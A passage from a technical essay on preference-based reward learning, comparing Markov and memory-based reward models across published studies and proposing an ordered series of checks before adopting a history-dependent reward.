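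Earlier questions can affect later answers too. Early and colleagues mention a model in which a person's state of mind changes from one query to the next. We can check for this by showing the pairs in random order and testing whether the answer to a pair depends on what the labeler saw just before it. Only memory of events within the trajectory can justify a history-dependent reward, because the agent will never experience the labeling session.

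### What published comparisons of models show

Knox and colleagues compared regret and return models of preferences using 1,812 preferences from 50 people recruited online, who judged the movements of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The researchers taught everyone the rewards first, so each model had only a scaling factor to fit. On held-out preferences, the regret model had a cross-entropy loss of 0.57 and the return model 0.62, where lower is better and guessing gives 0.69. Among pairs with the same difference in return, people also tended to prefer segments that improved the van's position.

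This is a fair comparison of two equally simple models, and its result is evidence against the assumption that people judge segments by the task's return. It isn't evidence against a Markov reward, because some Markov reward also fits regret in this task, and neither model had memory.

Early and colleagues compared models with and without memory, using labels generated by a program rather than by people. The program gave each trajectory a total return under a known history-dependent reward, so the labels were not comparisons. The memory models were LSTMs, neural networks that carry a hidden state from step to step. On the Key task, the Markov network had a mean squared error of 7.8 on the returns of new trajectories, while the three LSTMs had errors between 0.36 and 0.49. On most measures, the best LSTM did as badly as the Markov network with clean labels only when at least 30% of its own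 labels were swapped. The researchers built the tasks so that position alone couldn't explain the returns, and they chose the size of the hidden state knowing what it had to store. The results therefore show that such models can recover memory when it exists, but not how often people's preferences require it.

Kim and colleagues used human labels, which the researchers gave themselves. They answered 100 to 1,000 questions per task about pairs of three-second clips. They also trained every model on labels from a script that always chose the clip with the higher task return, which provides a useful control because those labels fit a Markov reward by construction. These are the average scores of the resulting agents:

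| Task and labels | Markov network | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, script | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Maze, people | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Walking and hopping, script | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Walking and hopping, people | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm, script | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| Robot arm, people | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

In the maze, the transformer leads the Markov network by 24 points on the script's labels and by 29 on people's labels. Most of its lead on people's labels can't come from memory in their preferences, since a similar lead appears with the script, which has no memory. Kim and colleagues suggest that using the history helps the transformer produce a reward that is easier to learn from.

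The walking and hopping tasks are better evidence for memory, because the lead over the Markov network is 0.5 points with scripted labels and 21 with human labels. But about 18 of those 21 points come from one of the four data sets, on which the Markov network's score averaged 11.6 with a standard deviation of 30 over eight runs. The models also differed in ways other than memory. The Markov network had two layers of 256 units and its own learning rate, and the researchers widened the LSTM to match the transformer but did not do the same for the Markov network.

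In a newer comparison, *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on 2,000 pairs labeled by 100 people. On six walking, running and hopping data sets, agents averaged 60.7 with a Markov network, 77.4 with a transformer and 84.3 with a mixture of four transformer "experts". In the same order, the averages were 25.6, 48.6 and 55.0 in the mazes, and 62.7, 73.4 and 74.6 on five robot-arm tasks with ten labelers. The Markov network came first on one robot-arm task, closing a window, by a margin well within the variation between runs.

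Yuan and colleagues argue that a Markov reward can't capture patterns that span several steps. One of their examples is a burst of speed that looks good but leads to a fall. A Markov reward can handle this by penalizing the fall heavily, which lowers the segment's return. The study did not include a scripted labeler with Markov preferences as a control, and the models again differed in size and design. The largest gap between the Markov network and the transformer was on the same hopping data set as in the study by Kim and colleagues, with different labelers. That data set would be a good choice for a direct test.

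Their results also varied with the number of labelers. With labels from only 10 people, the single transformer did about as well as the mixture. With the same number of labels from 100 people, it fell about 7 points behind, and the Markov network also did somewhat worse. A single reward model, with or without memory, seems to do worse when people disagree. However, the mixture chooses its experts based on the trajectory, not the labeler's identity, so it can't represent two people who rank the same pair differently. The comparison also doesn't include a separate Markov reward for each group of labelers, which would have tested whether pooling them explains the gap.

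High accuracy alone is weak evidence that a reward needs memory. *CHOP* (2026) trains a reward on human preferences between robot paths, and the reward ranks 83% of held-out pairs correctly. The alternatives the paper reports differ in how the network attends to the camera image. Without results from a Markov model of similar size on the same pairs, we can't tell how much of the 83% depends on seeing the whole path.

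### Adopting memory early or waiting

The main reason to adopt a reward model with memory early is that a Markov reward can misrepresent the goal without any sign of trouble during training. In the running example, it led an agent to an outcome the labeler had rejected. Kim and colleagues point out that a model with memory includes the Markov reward as a special case, since it can learn to ignore the past. If labels are plentiful and a wrong goal would be dangerous, adding memory seems to be a precaution with little downside.

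Adding memory to the reward has a greater downside when labels are scarce. With ten states and four actions, a stationary Markov reward has 40 unknowns. Remembering the previous action raises this to about 160, and remembering the previous two raises it to about 640. Random labels have an even chance of passing the test with 78 comparisons for the stationary reward, about 320 with one remembered action, and about 1,280 with two. With fewer comparisons, a reward with memory can fit almost any labels, including mistaken ones.

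Yuan and colleagues provide some evidence of this overfitting. They reversed additional labels at random and compared the single transformer with a group of Markov networks that filters out suspicious labels. The transformer led by 77.4 to 67.3 without extra errors, but trailed by 57.0 to 59.8 when an extra 30% of the labels were reversed. This shows that a model that can ignore the past won't necessarily do so. It doesn't show that memory always makes a model fragile, because the filter may explain the Markov networks' lead, and the mixture of transformers stayed ahead of both.

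A history-dependent reward also makes the agent's task harder. In experiments by Early and colleagues, agents that received the correct history-dependent reward but saw only their current position did poorly, because they couldn't tell which reward to expect. When Kim and colleagues gave their agents some history, in the form of the previous predicted reward, the average score in the maze fell from 49.4 to 37.8. They suspect the cause was the training algorithm, which other researchers had designed and tuned for Markov problems.

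Enlarging the state avoids much of this. A yes-or-no variable such as "has the key" only doubles the number of unknowns to 80. The agent can see it, and an engineer can check that it means what it should. The key variable is a form of memory, which is the usual objection to such variables, but a variable that someone has named and can inspect is still easier to learn and correct than a network's hidden state. A stronger objection is that nobody may know which variable is missing. A flexible model can then help with exploration, even if the final reward uses a simpler summary of the results.

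When labelers are still available, it is usually better to run the checks below before adopting a history-dependent reward, because they need far fewer labels than fitting a general one. If the task plainly involves a sequence, such as unlocking a door before opening it, the designer has little reason to wait and can add that piece of history to the state from the start.

### An order for the checks

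The cheapest checks come first, and each has a result that should stop the move to memory:

1. Repeat the comparisons in the certificate, as described earlier. Stop if the corrected labels fit a Markov reward, or if the remaining contradictions are no more common than the labeling error rate predicts.
2. Test each labeler separately. Stop if people contradict themselves no more often than their error rates predict, and fit separate Markov rewards instead. If nobody has enough labels for a test, collect more before going on.
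3. Enlarge the state. Try other discounts, the time step and anything visible on screen that the state omits, and show labelers what their view hides. Extra unknowns always make labels easier to fit, so repeat the analysis with a sham variable that takes random values. Stop if the real variable removes the contradictions and the sham one rarely does.
4. Try other models of how people choose. Add a value for the final state, switch to complete trajectories with a shared start, and reword the question. If the evidence depends on a link function, use only majority preferences. Stop if the violation disappears under any of these changes.
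5. Collect fresh comparisons designed to reject a Markov reward. Write down beforehand which preferences should reverse, and show the same continuations after different openings. Stop if the reversals don't appear in a set large enough to detect them.
6. Compare predictions on held-out labels, keeping all comparisons that share a trajectory on the same side of the split. For the Markov model, use the same network with earlier steps hidden, so that the two models differ only in memory. Stop if memory doesn't improve the predictions.

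The last step needs one more control, suggested by the script in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The tester fits the best Markov reward to the real labels, uses it to simulate a new set of labels with the same error rate, and trains both networks on that set. If memory helps as much on the simulated labels as on the real ones, the gain comes from the network rather than the labeler.

If none of the checks has ended the process, the certificate suggests which parts of the history the reward should depend on. In the running example, that is only the first action. A network that takes the whole history as input needs more data, so it is justified only if it predicts held-out labels better than a short summary like this one.
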